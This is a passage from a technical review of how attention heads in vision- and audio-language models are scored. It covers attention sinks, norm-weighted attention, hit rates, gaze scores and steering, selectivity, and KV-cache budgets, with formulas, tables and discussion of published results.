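Here $D$ is the length of the vector and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink coordinates. A token counts as a sink in a given layer if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20.

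They then stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks. Performance barely changed, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead. That drop is surprising because when Wu and colleagues removed half of the same model's image tokens at random, its score on MMMU-Pro, a test of expert-level questions about images, fell by only about two percentage points. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and the model scores only 33 per cent on MMMU-Pro to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

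In one set of photographs, 90.5 per cent of the visual sinks were in background regions, but so were 82.9 per cent of all image tokens.

Kang and colleagues used the sinks to choose what they call image-centric heads. They first discard heads that give less than 0.2 of their attention to the image. For the rest, they calculate the visual non-sink ratio, the fraction of image attention that falls outside the sinks:

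$$r(l,h) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{M} \setminus \mathcal{S}} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sink tokens in that layer. A head counts as image-centric if its ratio reaches a threshold, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the type of task. The selection is repeated for every text token, so a head can be image-centric for one token and not for the next.

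If image token 2 in the earlier example is a sink, head A has a ratio of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and head B has 0.06/0.60 = 0.10, so only head A could qualify. Head B did better on the concentration score of Bi and colleagues because most of its image attention fell on one token. Concentrated attention is therefore hard to interpret until one has checked for sinks.

Kang and colleagues also blocked image attention in the selected heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on the object-presence test POPE fell further than when they blocked it in random heads. Random heads are a weak comparison because many of them already give the image little attention. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when they blocked image attention in all the unselected heads. This result is more informative because those heads include some with high attention mass on sinks.

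### Why one sink test does not fit every model

The threshold of 20 is unreliable in some newer models. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video, audio and text. In deep layers, the threshold labelled most tokens as sinks, including those showing a helicopter when the question was about the helicopter. With nearly every image token in $\mathcal{S}$, the non-sink ratio would be close to zero for every head. An older test from language models, which requires a value above 100 that is also more than 1,000 times the layer's median, worked better and typically found one sink per layer.

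Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors of visual sinks on ten models. They defined a visual sink as an image token that lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if image attention were spread evenly across the image tokens. The length of a token's internal vector identified sinks well in some model families, but in the worst case it ranked a sink above an ordinary token only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

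The detector that worked in every model with strong sinks compares each image token's key with the text sink's key. Its score is the cosine of the angle between $k_j - \bar{k}$ and $k_t - \bar{k}$, where $k_j$ is the image token's key, $k_t$ is the text sink's key and $\bar{k}$ is the average image key. It ranked sinks above other tokens at least 99 per cent of the time. On this account, a visual sink is an image token whose key points the same way as the text sink's key, relative to the average image key.

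Zhang and colleagues tested this by editing the keys of the visual sinks to remove their alignment with the text sink. In the four models that had strong visual sinks and full attention in every layer, the attention that the visual sinks lost went to the text sink. Attention to the object in question stayed the same, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. So much of these heads' apparent attention to the image was the backbone's ordinary sink attention, which landed on image tokens because their keys happened to align with the text sink.

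The amount of attention that sinks hold varies greatly between models, which makes attention mass hard to compare across them. At the layer where the effect was strongest, visual sinks held 66 per cent of the image attention in Qwen3-VL-8B. They held 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B but only 2 per cent in InternVL3-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different text backbone. The layers where sinks appear also vary. Kang and colleagues found sinks from layer 2 onwards in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) examined four layers of an audio-visual model and found sinks among the video tokens only in layer 31.

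Some visual sinks carry information about the image. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguished sinks that form in the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B from those that already have unusually long vectors in the image encoder. Both kinds received over seven times as much attention per token as ordinary image tokens. When Luo and colleagues converted the encoder's sinks into words, those from photographs of cats mostly produced words related to cats. With only these few tokens as visual input, models did well on questions about the general content of simple images, though removing them improved answers to questions about local details.

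The encoder's sinks have their extreme values in other coordinates (982, 2494 and 3263), so Kang and colleagues' test would generally classify them as non-sink tokens. A test based on attention alone could discard them along with their content.

Gemma 4 is another exception. In its windowed layers, question tokens often cannot attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Zhang and colleagues found that these image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and that editing their keys changes the model's output. Excluding these tokens from the attention mass would hide information that the heads copy.

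### Weighting attention by the size of the values

Because a large weight on a small value vector writes little, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product of the two. In the notation used above, token $j$ adds the vector $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to token $i$, and its contribution is the length of that vector, $A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$. Adding up the contributions gives a norm-weighted version of attention mass:

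$$a_{\text{norm}}(l,h) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert}$$

The made-up head in the first section gave 91 per cent of its attention to the image, but its output came mostly from text. If the output projection preserves the lengths of the head's value vectors, the image's norm-weighted share is 17 per cent.

Kobayashi and colleagues developed the method on BERT, whose heads give very large weights to the token that separates two passages. They found that this separator contributed little. The more attention it received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of -0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. These results support an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to copy.

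Visual sinks behave similarly. Kang and colleagues found that they contribute much less to the text tokens than other image tokens. In the four models whose keys Zhang and colleagues edited, visual sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the image attention at the peak layer but supplied 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output, measured by length. Norm weighting therefore corrects for most sinks without a separate test to find them. It would keep the image sinks of Gemma 4, because their values are not small.

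But length measures how much a head writes, which later layers may not use. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel out. Conversely, a short vector may matter if a head adds it everywhere. Yoo and colleagues argue that because most tokens attend strongly to the text sink, its small value acts as a constant that the head adds to all of them.

When they set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, the sink pattern largely disappeared and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on a set of audio-visual questions fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent. The drop could come from the missing constant or from the heads having to place their attention elsewhere. Either way, the result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because they removed only the visual sinks and the text sink could still receive the attention those sinks had drawn.

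Yoo and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Some heads that gave most of their attention to sinks were useful, while removing others improved accuracy, so a high sink share doesn't prove that a head does nothing.

### The same passage as sound, page and text

Comparisons between modalities usually involve different content as well as different tokens. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) held the content fixed. They gave the models each of 40 passages from a reading test as speech, as an image of a printed page and as text, followed by the same multiple-choice question. They measured attention from the text positions at layer 2.

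| Model and form of the passage | Tokens (median) | Attention mass | Attention per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% | 32 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% | 31 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% | 33 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% | 29 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% | 30 of 40 |
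| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% | 30 of 40 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, speech | 1,125 | 11.7% | 0.0104% | 30 of 40 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, page | 1,792 | 10.6% | 0.0059% | 31 of 40 |

In the largest model, the text version received about six times as much attention as the page, and about twenty times as much per token, yet the model answered almost the same number of questions correctly with each. Speech received more than twice as much attention as the page with nearly the same number of tokens, so the even-spread correction would not remove the difference. A single threshold, such as Kang and colleagues' 0.2, could therefore select many more audio heads than image heads in a model that understands both equally well.

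With only 40 questions, the experiment could miss a moderate difference in accuracy. It also covers just one early layer, and a model may use a page's content in later layers. Still, attention differed sixfold with no visible loss of accuracy, which makes it hard to treat attention mass as a measure of how much a model relies on a modality.

### Neglect or less processing

Wu and colleagues describe low attention to images and audio as under-use. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that image tokens need less processing because an encoder has already extracted much of their meaning. Text tokens, by contrast, enter the backbone as plain word embeddings and acquire their meaning in context, layer by layer.

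To test this in PaliGemma-3B, Shanbhag and colleagues chose eight meaningful words from each image's caption and replaced the image token most similar to each word with that word's text token. Across 100 samples, attention to the replaced positions rose in early, middle and late layers. Since the replacement kept the meaning the same, they conclude that the model gives text tokens more attention because those tokens are less developed.

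That last step is doubtful. The most similar image token may still mean something quite different, because image and text embeddings occupy largely separate regions. The inserted word also appeared in the caption, and some heads attend strongly to repeated words. A simpler possibility is that the backbone learned its queries and keys mostly from text, so text vectors match them better. Inserting unrelated words would help distinguish these explanations.

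Another of their experiments supports the idea more directly. They replaced the image tokens' vectors in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. The model's output hardly changed, whereas doing the same with the text tokens changed it drastically. The image tokens apparently needed little of the processing in between. But the text tokens may already contain the image content by layer 15, in which case changes to the image tokens would matter less.

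The best evidence for neglect comes from Wu and colleagues, who sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's MDI. Removing the image reduced accuracy from 30 to 10 per cent in the group where the model favoured text most, but raised it from 15 to 20 per cent in the group where it favoured text least. The model seemed to give images the least attention on the questions that needed them most, yet it still made good use of those images, since it did much worse without them. All four accuracies are multiples of five, which suggests that the groups were very small.

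Low attention alone is therefore not evidence of neglect. The same-passage experiment fits better with the view that models can extract what they need from images and audio with relatively little attention, though it does not show that less processing is the reason. Evidence of neglect has to come from the model's answers. When Wu and colleagues removed 90 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, the MDI in the last layers fell from 15.6 to about 3.5 whether they kept the most informative tokens or random ones, but accuracy was 33.7 per cent with the informative tokens and 30.3 per cent with the random ones.

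## Scoring heads by whether they look at the right part of the input

A head's attention mass is the same whether it attends to a sink, the background or the object in question. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only the attention that falls on the part of the image or recording that matters for the current word or question. This requires a task in which they know which part that is. Transcribing text from an image is one such task, because every word the model writes appears at a known place in the image.

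### The hit rate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *SparseMM* on 1,000 images from Synthdog, a collection of artificial documents. For each image, they had a list of the words and the box around each word. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Ask the model to read out the text in the image.
2. For each token the model writes, find the box around the same text in the image.
3. List the image tokens that cover this box.
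4. For every head, find the one token in the whole input that receives its largest attention weight.
5. If that token is on the list, record a hit and add 1 divided by the length of the list to the head's score. Otherwise, add nothing.
6. Average over all the tokens the model writes, combine the results for the 1,000 images and rescale them.

If $R_i$ is the set of image tokens that show the $i$-th written token and $|R_i|$ is their number, the score before rescaling is

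$$S(l,h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j A^{(l,h)}_{ij} \in R_i\right]}{|R_i|}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Wang and colleagues divide by the size of the region because a small region is harder to hit. This also stops large regions from inflating the scores of heads that guess at random. A head that picks one of $n$ image tokens at random hits a region of $r$ tokens with probability $r/n$ and then scores $1/r$, so its expected score is $1/n$ whatever the size of the region.

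For heads that do better than chance, however, small text counts for more. Suppose a poster reads "SALE ends Sunday", and the three words cover 8, 2 and 4 image tokens. A head that hits "SALE" and "Sunday" scores (1/8 + 1/4)/3 = 0.125. A head that hits only "ends" scores (1/2)/3 = 0.167, so it ranks higher despite having half as many hits.

Visual sinks rarely inflate the hit rate, because a head that always attends to the same background patch will rarely score a hit. The sink at the start of the text is a bigger problem, because it often receives a head's largest weight. A head that gives 45 per cent of its attention to the start token and 40 per cent to exactly the right image token scores zero, even if it does this for every word. A low hit rate is therefore poor evidence that a head ignores the image.

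### Under 5 per cent of heads, or nearly half

Wang and colleagues found that fewer than about 5 per cent of heads scored highly, while most scored close to zero. They call the high-scoring ones visual heads and found them in models built on different text backbones, including Vicuna and Qwen2. The percentage is only approximate because it comes from a plot of the scores, not a fixed cut-off.

They also disabled the top-scoring heads and tested the model on reading text in images. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. Disabling the top 5 per cent reduced accuracy considerably more than disabling the next 5 per cent, which supports the idea that a small group of heads matters most for this task.

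A search based on attention mass gives a very different count. *MaskCD* (Deng and Yang, 2025) prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 photographs and recorded each head's attention mass on the image for every generated token. A head counted as an "image head" if its mass passed a threshold for any token. Of the 1,024 heads, 192 (19 per cent) qualified at a threshold of 0.95, and 506 (49 per cent) qualified at 0.5.

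The two counts measure different things, and neither alone shows how many heads process images. A head that ignores content can pass most of Deng and Yang's thresholds because most of the input is image tokens. The hit rate, by contrast, requires the head's strongest weight to land on the right few tokens out of hundreds.

Deng and Yang wanted the image heads for a practical purpose, to stop models describing objects that are not in the picture. They ran the model a second time with the output of these heads set to zero, and used the result as an example of what the model would write with little visual information. The final prediction moves away from this version:

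$$(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{normal}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

Here $z$ is the model's scores for each possible next token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 50.2 to 40.6 per cent. It makes sense to select many heads for this use, because the second run should contain as little of the image as possible.

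### A memory budget based on the ranking

Wang and colleagues used their scores to save memory. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. This KV cache grows with the length of the input, and image tokens made up at least 90 per cent of the input in their tests. If only a few heads need the details of the image, the others can keep far fewer tokens.

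With a total budget of $B$ tokens for $N$ heads, head $h$ may keep

$$b_h = w + \rho\,\frac{B - Nw}{N} + (1-\rho)(B - Nw)\,\frac{S_h}{\sum_{h'} S_{h'}}$$

The first part, $w$, is a window of the 32 most recent tokens, which every head keeps. The second is an equal share of a tenth of the remaining budget ($\rho = 0.1$). The third is a share of the rest in proportion to the head's visual score. With an average budget of 256 tokens per head, a head with a score of zero keeps about 54 tokens, and one with five times the average score keeps about 1,060. Within its budget, each head keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt.

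With this budget of 256 tokens, about 11 per cent of the average input, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B was as accurate on TextVQA as with its full cache. Competing methods lost about three percentage points.

Wang and colleagues replaced the visual scores with random ones to test whether the ranking itself helped. The second comparison is with SnapKV, an earlier method that gives every head the same budget. The table shows accuracy with very small caches, where the differences are largest.

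| Model and test | Tokens per head | Visual scores | Equal budgets (SnapKV) | Random scores | Visual scores, largest cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, OCRBench | 64 | 47.8% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OCRBench | 64 | 74.3% | 62.4% | 48.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMBench | 48 | 77.9% | 73.8% | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VQAv2 | 48 | 74.4% | 72.0% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
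| Qwen2-VL-7B, GQA | 48 | 60.9% | 59.2% | 59.4% | 64.5% |

Giving every head an equal budget is a fairer baseline than setting budgets by random scores, which can happen to give an important head too little. For Qwen2-VL-7B on OCRBench, visual scores beat random scores by 25 points but equal budgets by only 12.

OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images, the same task used to score the heads. The advantage over equal budgets shrinks to about four points on MMBench and two on GQA and VQAv2, which ask more general questions about pictures. The heads may mainly read text and help somewhat with other tasks. This explanation fits the results at least as well as Wang and colleagues' argument that the heads serve visual tasks of every kind.

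Repeating the search on two other collections of images with text produced similar maps of high-scoring heads. When Wang and colleagues instead matched the names of objects to boxes in ordinary photographs, the map varied more and the resulting budgets worked less well. They attribute this to the larger boxes, which make the match between word and image less exact. The heads that locate objects might also differ from those found using images with text.

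Low-scoring heads also needed some memory. With $\rho = 0$, a head with no hits kept only the 32 most recent tokens, and the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B on OCRBench fell from 51.9 to 14.5 per cent. A modest preference for visual heads produced most of the gain. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B scored 46.0 per cent when the budget ignored the visual scores, 51.0 when the scores decided a fifth of the shared budget, and 52.2 when they decided nine tenths.

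The ranking improves accuracy but not speed. With inputs of 16,000 tokens, the smaller cache reduced the average delay in generating text from 52.9 to 37.1 milliseconds, but SnapKV reduced it to 35.3 milliseconds with a cache of the same size.

### The same idea for speech

Words in speech can also be matched to places in the input, because each word in a transcript occupies a known stretch of the recording. *AudioKV* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team despite the similar names) used this match to find heads that attend to the right moment.

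They first ran WhisperX, a speech recogniser that gives the start and end time of every word, and kept only words with a timing confidence of at least 95 per cent. They then converted the times into audio tokens, assuming that each token covers an equal length of the recording. In a 30-second clip with 750 audio tokens, a word that lasts from 12.0 to 12.4 seconds covers tokens 300 to 310.

As the model writes this word in its transcript, each head's score is the proportion of its 24 most-attended tokens that fall within the word's span:

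$$r_t(l,h) = \frac{\left|\text{Top}_{24}\!\left(A^{(l,h)}_{t}\right) \cap R_t\right|}{24}$$

If 9 of the 24 fall within tokens 300 to 310, the head scores 0.375 for that step. Its final score is the average over all the steps the researchers could match to a word.

Counting 24 tokens instead of one solves the problem with the text sink, because the sink takes up only one of the 24 places. But the score does not measure how large the weights are, so a head that gives 99 per cent of its attention to the sink can still score well if the largest of its remaining weights happen to fall at the right moment.

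Long words also contribute more to the average than short ones, the reverse of SparseMM, where small image regions contribute more. The word in the example covers 11 tokens, so no head can score above 11/24, or 0.46, for it. The maximum for a word half as long is about half that.

AudioKV gives each head a share of the cache proportional to its score. It smooths the importance of the audio tokens over time before choosing which to keep, so that a head does not keep a few tight clusters and lose everything in between. Qwen3-Omni-30B transcribed long English recordings with 97.8 per cent accuracy using 40 per cent of the cache, compared with 98.3 per cent using the full cache.

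The method did best in English. Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 89.2 per cent in French, from 95.5 to 86.0 in German and from 96.9 to 83.6 in Spanish. In Mandarin it fell from 93.7 per cent to zero, meaning the transcript had at least as many errors as there were characters to transcribe, usually because the model had begun to repeat itself. The four competing methods did much worse, scoring zero in every language at this cache size, except for one that reached 60.6 per cent in English.

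Part of the improvement comes from the smoothing. In a test on long English recordings with half the cache, AudioKV reached 91.4 per cent without smoothing and up to 94.7 per cent with it. Even without smoothing it consistently beat SnapKV, so giving more memory to the high-scoring heads helps. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare their head scores with random ones.

The benefit was again much smaller on tasks unlike the one used for scoring. On four sets of spoken questions, AudioKV raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by only 0.4 to 1.5 points over the best competing method. Heads that follow a recording word by word may be essential for transcribing it but less important for answering a question about it.

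### The gaze score

The hit rate works only if the output repeats the input word for word. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) removed this restriction by changing the question while keeping the image the same. They placed six comic panels side by side in one image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on. A head that responds to the question should move its attention from panel to panel.

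For each head, they recorded how much attention the last prompt token gave to each panel and averaged the results over 500 strips. This produces a table of six rows and six columns, in which $M_{kj}$ is the attention mass on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. The gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

$$G(l,h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} M^{(l,h)}_{kk}$$

Most of the model's 1,152 heads scored 0.05 or less, but a few scored above 0.5. The top 100, which Gandikota and Bau call gaze heads, were mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip instead of answering a question about one panel, these heads' attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, then moved to the next within a few tokens. When the model was prompted to describe the panels in reverse order, the attention moved in reverse too.

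### Redirecting the gaze heads

To test whether the heads influence the answer, Gandikota and Bau steered the heads' attention towards one panel of a comic strip. Before the softmax, they added 10,000 to each selected head's scores for that panel's image tokens and subtracted 10,000 from its scores for the tokens of the other five panels. They then asked the model about the main event in the whole strip. In one example, the unsteered model summarised a dog's camping adventure, but when the heads were steered towards the last panel, it answered only "A campfire."

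The test covered every panel of 500 new strips, 3,000 trials in all. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel each answer described, and incoherent answers counted as failures. Steering the 100 gaze heads produced a description of the target panel in 83.1 per cent of trials, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from random guessing. Steering all 1,152 heads succeeded in only 0.9 per cent, because the model stopped producing coherent text.

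Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 succeeded in 14.6 per cent of trials. When Gandikota and Bau instead drew the random heads from below the median, the success rate was 38.6 per cent, more than twice the rate for guessing. The gaze heads still did far better, but other heads can evidently influence the answer if steering forces their attention onto one panel.

The edit is also far stronger than anything that happens in normal use. *Inherited Heads* explains that a head steered with a bias of 10,000 attends to almost nothing but the target, so it also loses its usual attention to text and sinks. A bias of 10 worked nearly as well, with 79.8 per cent success, but a bias of 1 reached only 33.2 per cent. The experiment shows that these heads can control which panel the model describes, but not what they contribute without intervention. A later patching study examined what information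 they carry.

The 83.1 per cent success rate is the best result from several settings. With 50 gaze heads the rate was 63.2 per cent, and with 200 it was 73.0 per cent. Across five wordings of the question, it ranged from 64.7 to 83.1 per cent. Gandikota and Bau identified the heads using separate comics, but they compared different numbers of heads on the same 500 strips they used for the main result, so that result may be slightly optimistic.

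The same heads also worked on ordinary photographs, so they aren't limited to comic panels. Gandikota and Bau directed them to the box around one object and asked for the main object in "this part of the image". The model gave the right answer in 76.5 per cent of about 23,000 trials, compared with 25.9 per cent for random heads. Accuracy was lower for small objects, at 61.7 per cent.

### Models in which steering worked less well

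Gandikota and Bau repeated the search in other models. Using the best group size for each model, steering succeeded in 62.7 to 68.7 per cent of trials in Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5. The success rate was only 39.0 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 35.3 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 8.3 per cent in Bunny-3B. The developers of the first three models trained the image encoder together with the language model, while those of the last three kept it frozen. Gandikota and Bau hypothesise that gaze heads form only if the encoder is trained too.

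There are reasons to doubt this. Kang and colleagues located objects using three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B, so heads can find the right place even when the encoder is frozen. The comic strips may also have been unusually difficult for this model because its software accepts only square images, and squeezing a strip into a square left each panel only four image tokens wide.

*Inherited Heads* also reports the opposite pattern for two of the models. Heads with high gaze scores redirected Bunny in 40.8 and 38.3 per cent of trials with two layouts, compared with 22.5 and 4.2 per cent for random heads. They redirected Qwen2-VL in only 17.5 per cent of trials. The two studies used different methods to judge the answers, which could explain some of the disagreement, but a rule about encoders should not reverse when the test changes.

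### Comparison with Image Heads and Localization Heads

Gandikota and Bau applied the same steering to heads chosen by two earlier methods. To find Image Heads, they followed Deng and Yang's published code and ranked heads by how far their attention mass on the image exceeded the layer average. To find Localization Heads, they used Kang and colleagues' criteria of high attention mass and low spatial entropy. All the results are for Qwen3-VL-8B.

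| Heads steered | Gaze score | Image Heads | Localization Heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

The gaze score's advantage is clearest when few heads are selected. Ten gaze heads redirected almost half of the answers, while the ten heads with the most unusual attention mass did no better than random ones. Selecting 100 heads by attention mass alone redirected 69.0 per cent of answers, so this method identifies many useful heads but does not rank them at the top.

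The three criteria mostly select different heads. The gaze heads share 43 of their top 100 with Image Heads and 26 with Localization Heads. Only 13 heads appear in all three lists, which is still many more than the roughly one expected by chance. "The visual heads of Qwen3-VL-8B" could therefore refer to three largely separate groups.

The comparison favoured the gaze score in two ways. First, its heads were chosen using questions about comic panels, and the test also used comic panels. Second, Gandikota and Bau changed a detail of the localisation method that may matter a great deal. They averaged each head's attention over all six questions and all the strips before calculating spatial entropy, whereas Kang and colleagues calculated it separately for each image. After averaging, a head whose attention moved perfectly from panel to panel would appear to attend to the whole strip, so the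 method could reject exactly the heads the test required.

### Selectivity

The gaze score still includes a head's overall level of attention to the image. *Inherited Heads* compares it with a version that removes this level by dividing each row of the table by its total before taking the average:

$$\text{selectivity}(l,h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{M^{(l,h)}_{kk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} M^{(l,h)}_{kj}}$$

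A head's selectivity is the fraction of its attention to the image or recording that falls on the part the question asks about. Selectivity averages 1/6 for a head whose attention doesn't depend on the question, and is 1 for a head that attends only to the part asked about.

In a made-up example, two heads process an input with six segments. Head A puts 0.12 of its attention on each segment, whatever the question. Head B puts 0.05 on the right segment and 0.002 on each of the others.

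| | Right segment | Each other segment | All six segments | Gaze score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Head A ranks first by gaze score, even though it does not respond to the question. It would also outrank most heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, where most scored 0.05 or less. Ranking by selectivity instead puts head B first.

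Gandikota and Bau considered dividing by the total but decided against it. They wanted heads that both attend to the image and concentrate on the right panel, and a head that gives the image almost no attention can still score perfectly after the division if that attention falls on the right panel. If all of head B's weights were a hundred times smaller, its selectivity would still be 0.83, but it would give only 0.06 per cent of its attention to the input. Steering it might work, since the edit supplies the missing attention, but in normal use it could copy almost nothing from the image.

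Each score therefore misses something that the other measures. The choice between them can matter a great deal. When *Inherited Heads* used both to find heads that track speakers in a recording, the two lists of top 100 heads had as few as four heads in common in one model.

### Filtering by attention mass, then by movement

One solution is to apply the two requirements in turn. Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) did this in *GRIT* to find heads that show where a model is attending as it writes each word. They studied models that reach the right answer despite misreading part of an image. In multi-step reasoning tasks on text-heavy images, 35.3 per cent of the correct answers they examined contained such a mistake.

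Their method first ranks heads by average attention mass on the image, measured from the tokens of the model's own answers to 1,000 questions, and keeps the top 50. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 784 heads, this removes the ones that barely attend to the image. It then ranks the remaining 50 by how much their attention moves as the model writes. If $\mathbf{a}_t$ is a head's attention to each image token while the model writes token $t$, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average over all $T$ written tokens, the measure is

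$$D(l,h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{a}_t, \bar{\mathbf{a}})\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two attention patterns have the same shape, so a head whose attention never shifts scores 0. A head that alternates between two image tokens scores 0.29, and one that switches among four, attending to each equally often, scores 0.5. The five highest-scoring heads are called "Visual Tracker Heads". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they are in five different layers between 8 and 26.

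The order of the steps matters because the cosine, like selectivity, does not depend on the total amount of attention. Without the first filter, a head with negligible attention to the image could rank first. The filter would probably remove head B from the example above, even though that head responds to the question. Head A would pass the first step but fail the second if its attention stayed the same throughout the answer.

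Unlike the hit rate and the gaze score, this method doesn't require anyone to know which part of the image is relevant, so it can use ordinary questions and answers. But it rewards any movement, so a head that jumped between unrelated patches would score as well as one that followed the text.

Cho and colleagues found that their five tracker heads gave less attention to the image, and spread it more widely, when the model wrote something it had misread than when it read correctly. They used this pattern to change reinforcement learning, in which a model normally learns from every token of a correct answer. Their version skips tokens for which these heads' attention to the image is both weak and diffuse.

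Skipping these tokens raised the model's accuracy on OCR-Reasoning, a test of reasoning about text in images, from 19.6 to 24.0 per cent. Skipping random tokens gave 19.5 per cent, so the tracker heads' attention contains useful information about which words to trust. Using three or ten heads instead of five made little difference in the full system. Cho and colleagues did not try five heads chosen by attention mass alone, so it is unclear how much the second filter adds.

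## Choosing audio heads whose attention predicts a correct answer

In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya looked for heads whose attention to the audio varies with the model's accuracy. Accuracy can be measured on any question with a known answer, including questions about the mood of a piece of music. A hit rate can't be computed for those questions because there is no single moment in the recording that a head should attend to.

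### Models that neglect the recording

The method is meant for audio models that answer from the text and neglect the recording. In *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models rely on sound or text, models often scored above 60 per cent for acoustic sensitivity but below 20 per cent for acoustic robustness. The paper concludes that they detect the acoustic evidence but don't act on it. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), four models answered 77 to 97 per cent of questions correctly from audio alone, yet preferred the text when the two conflicted. Telling them that the text was deliberately corrupted reduced this preference by 80 per cent, which suggests that the problem is how the backbone weighs its inputs rather than how well the models perceive audio.

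Glazer and colleagues studied Qwen2-Audio-7B and R1-AQA, which each have 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32). In *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made R1-AQA by training Qwen2-Audio for another 500 steps on about 38,000 audio questions. Similar results in both models are therefore weaker evidence than similar results in two unrelated models would be.

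The test was MMAU (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), a multiple-choice benchmark covering speech, environmental sounds and music. Qwen2-Audio neglects the audio in this benchmark less than some models do. When Sakshi and colleagues replaced the recordings with noise, its accuracy fell significantly, while that of another model, SALMONN, hardly changed.

### From attention to a listening score

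The selection has four steps.

1. Give the model a calibration set of multiple-choice questions and record whether it answers each one correctly.
2. For each question, record every head's attention mass on the audio, measured from the last prompt token.
3. For each head, calculate the correlation between this attention and correctness.
4. Keep the 20 heads with the largest correlations, ignoring the sign.

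Because an answer is either right or wrong, the correlation has a simple form. If $p$ is the fraction of questions the model gets right and $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's attention mass across questions, then

$$\rho(l,h) = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{right}} - \bar{a}_{\text{wrong}}}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the head's average attention mass on questions the model gets right and wrong. For a model that is right half the time, a correlation of 0.2 means that these averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations.

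The criterion excludes heads that attend heavily to the audio regardless of the question, because their attention does not vary with correctness. But it ignores how much the attention changes, so a head whose attention rises from 0.010 to 0.012 on correct answers could rank near the top.

Glazer and colleagues combine the 20 heads into one listening score for each question:

$$A_{\text{spec}} = \frac{\sum \rho(l,h)\,a(l,h)}{\sum |\rho(l,h)|}$$

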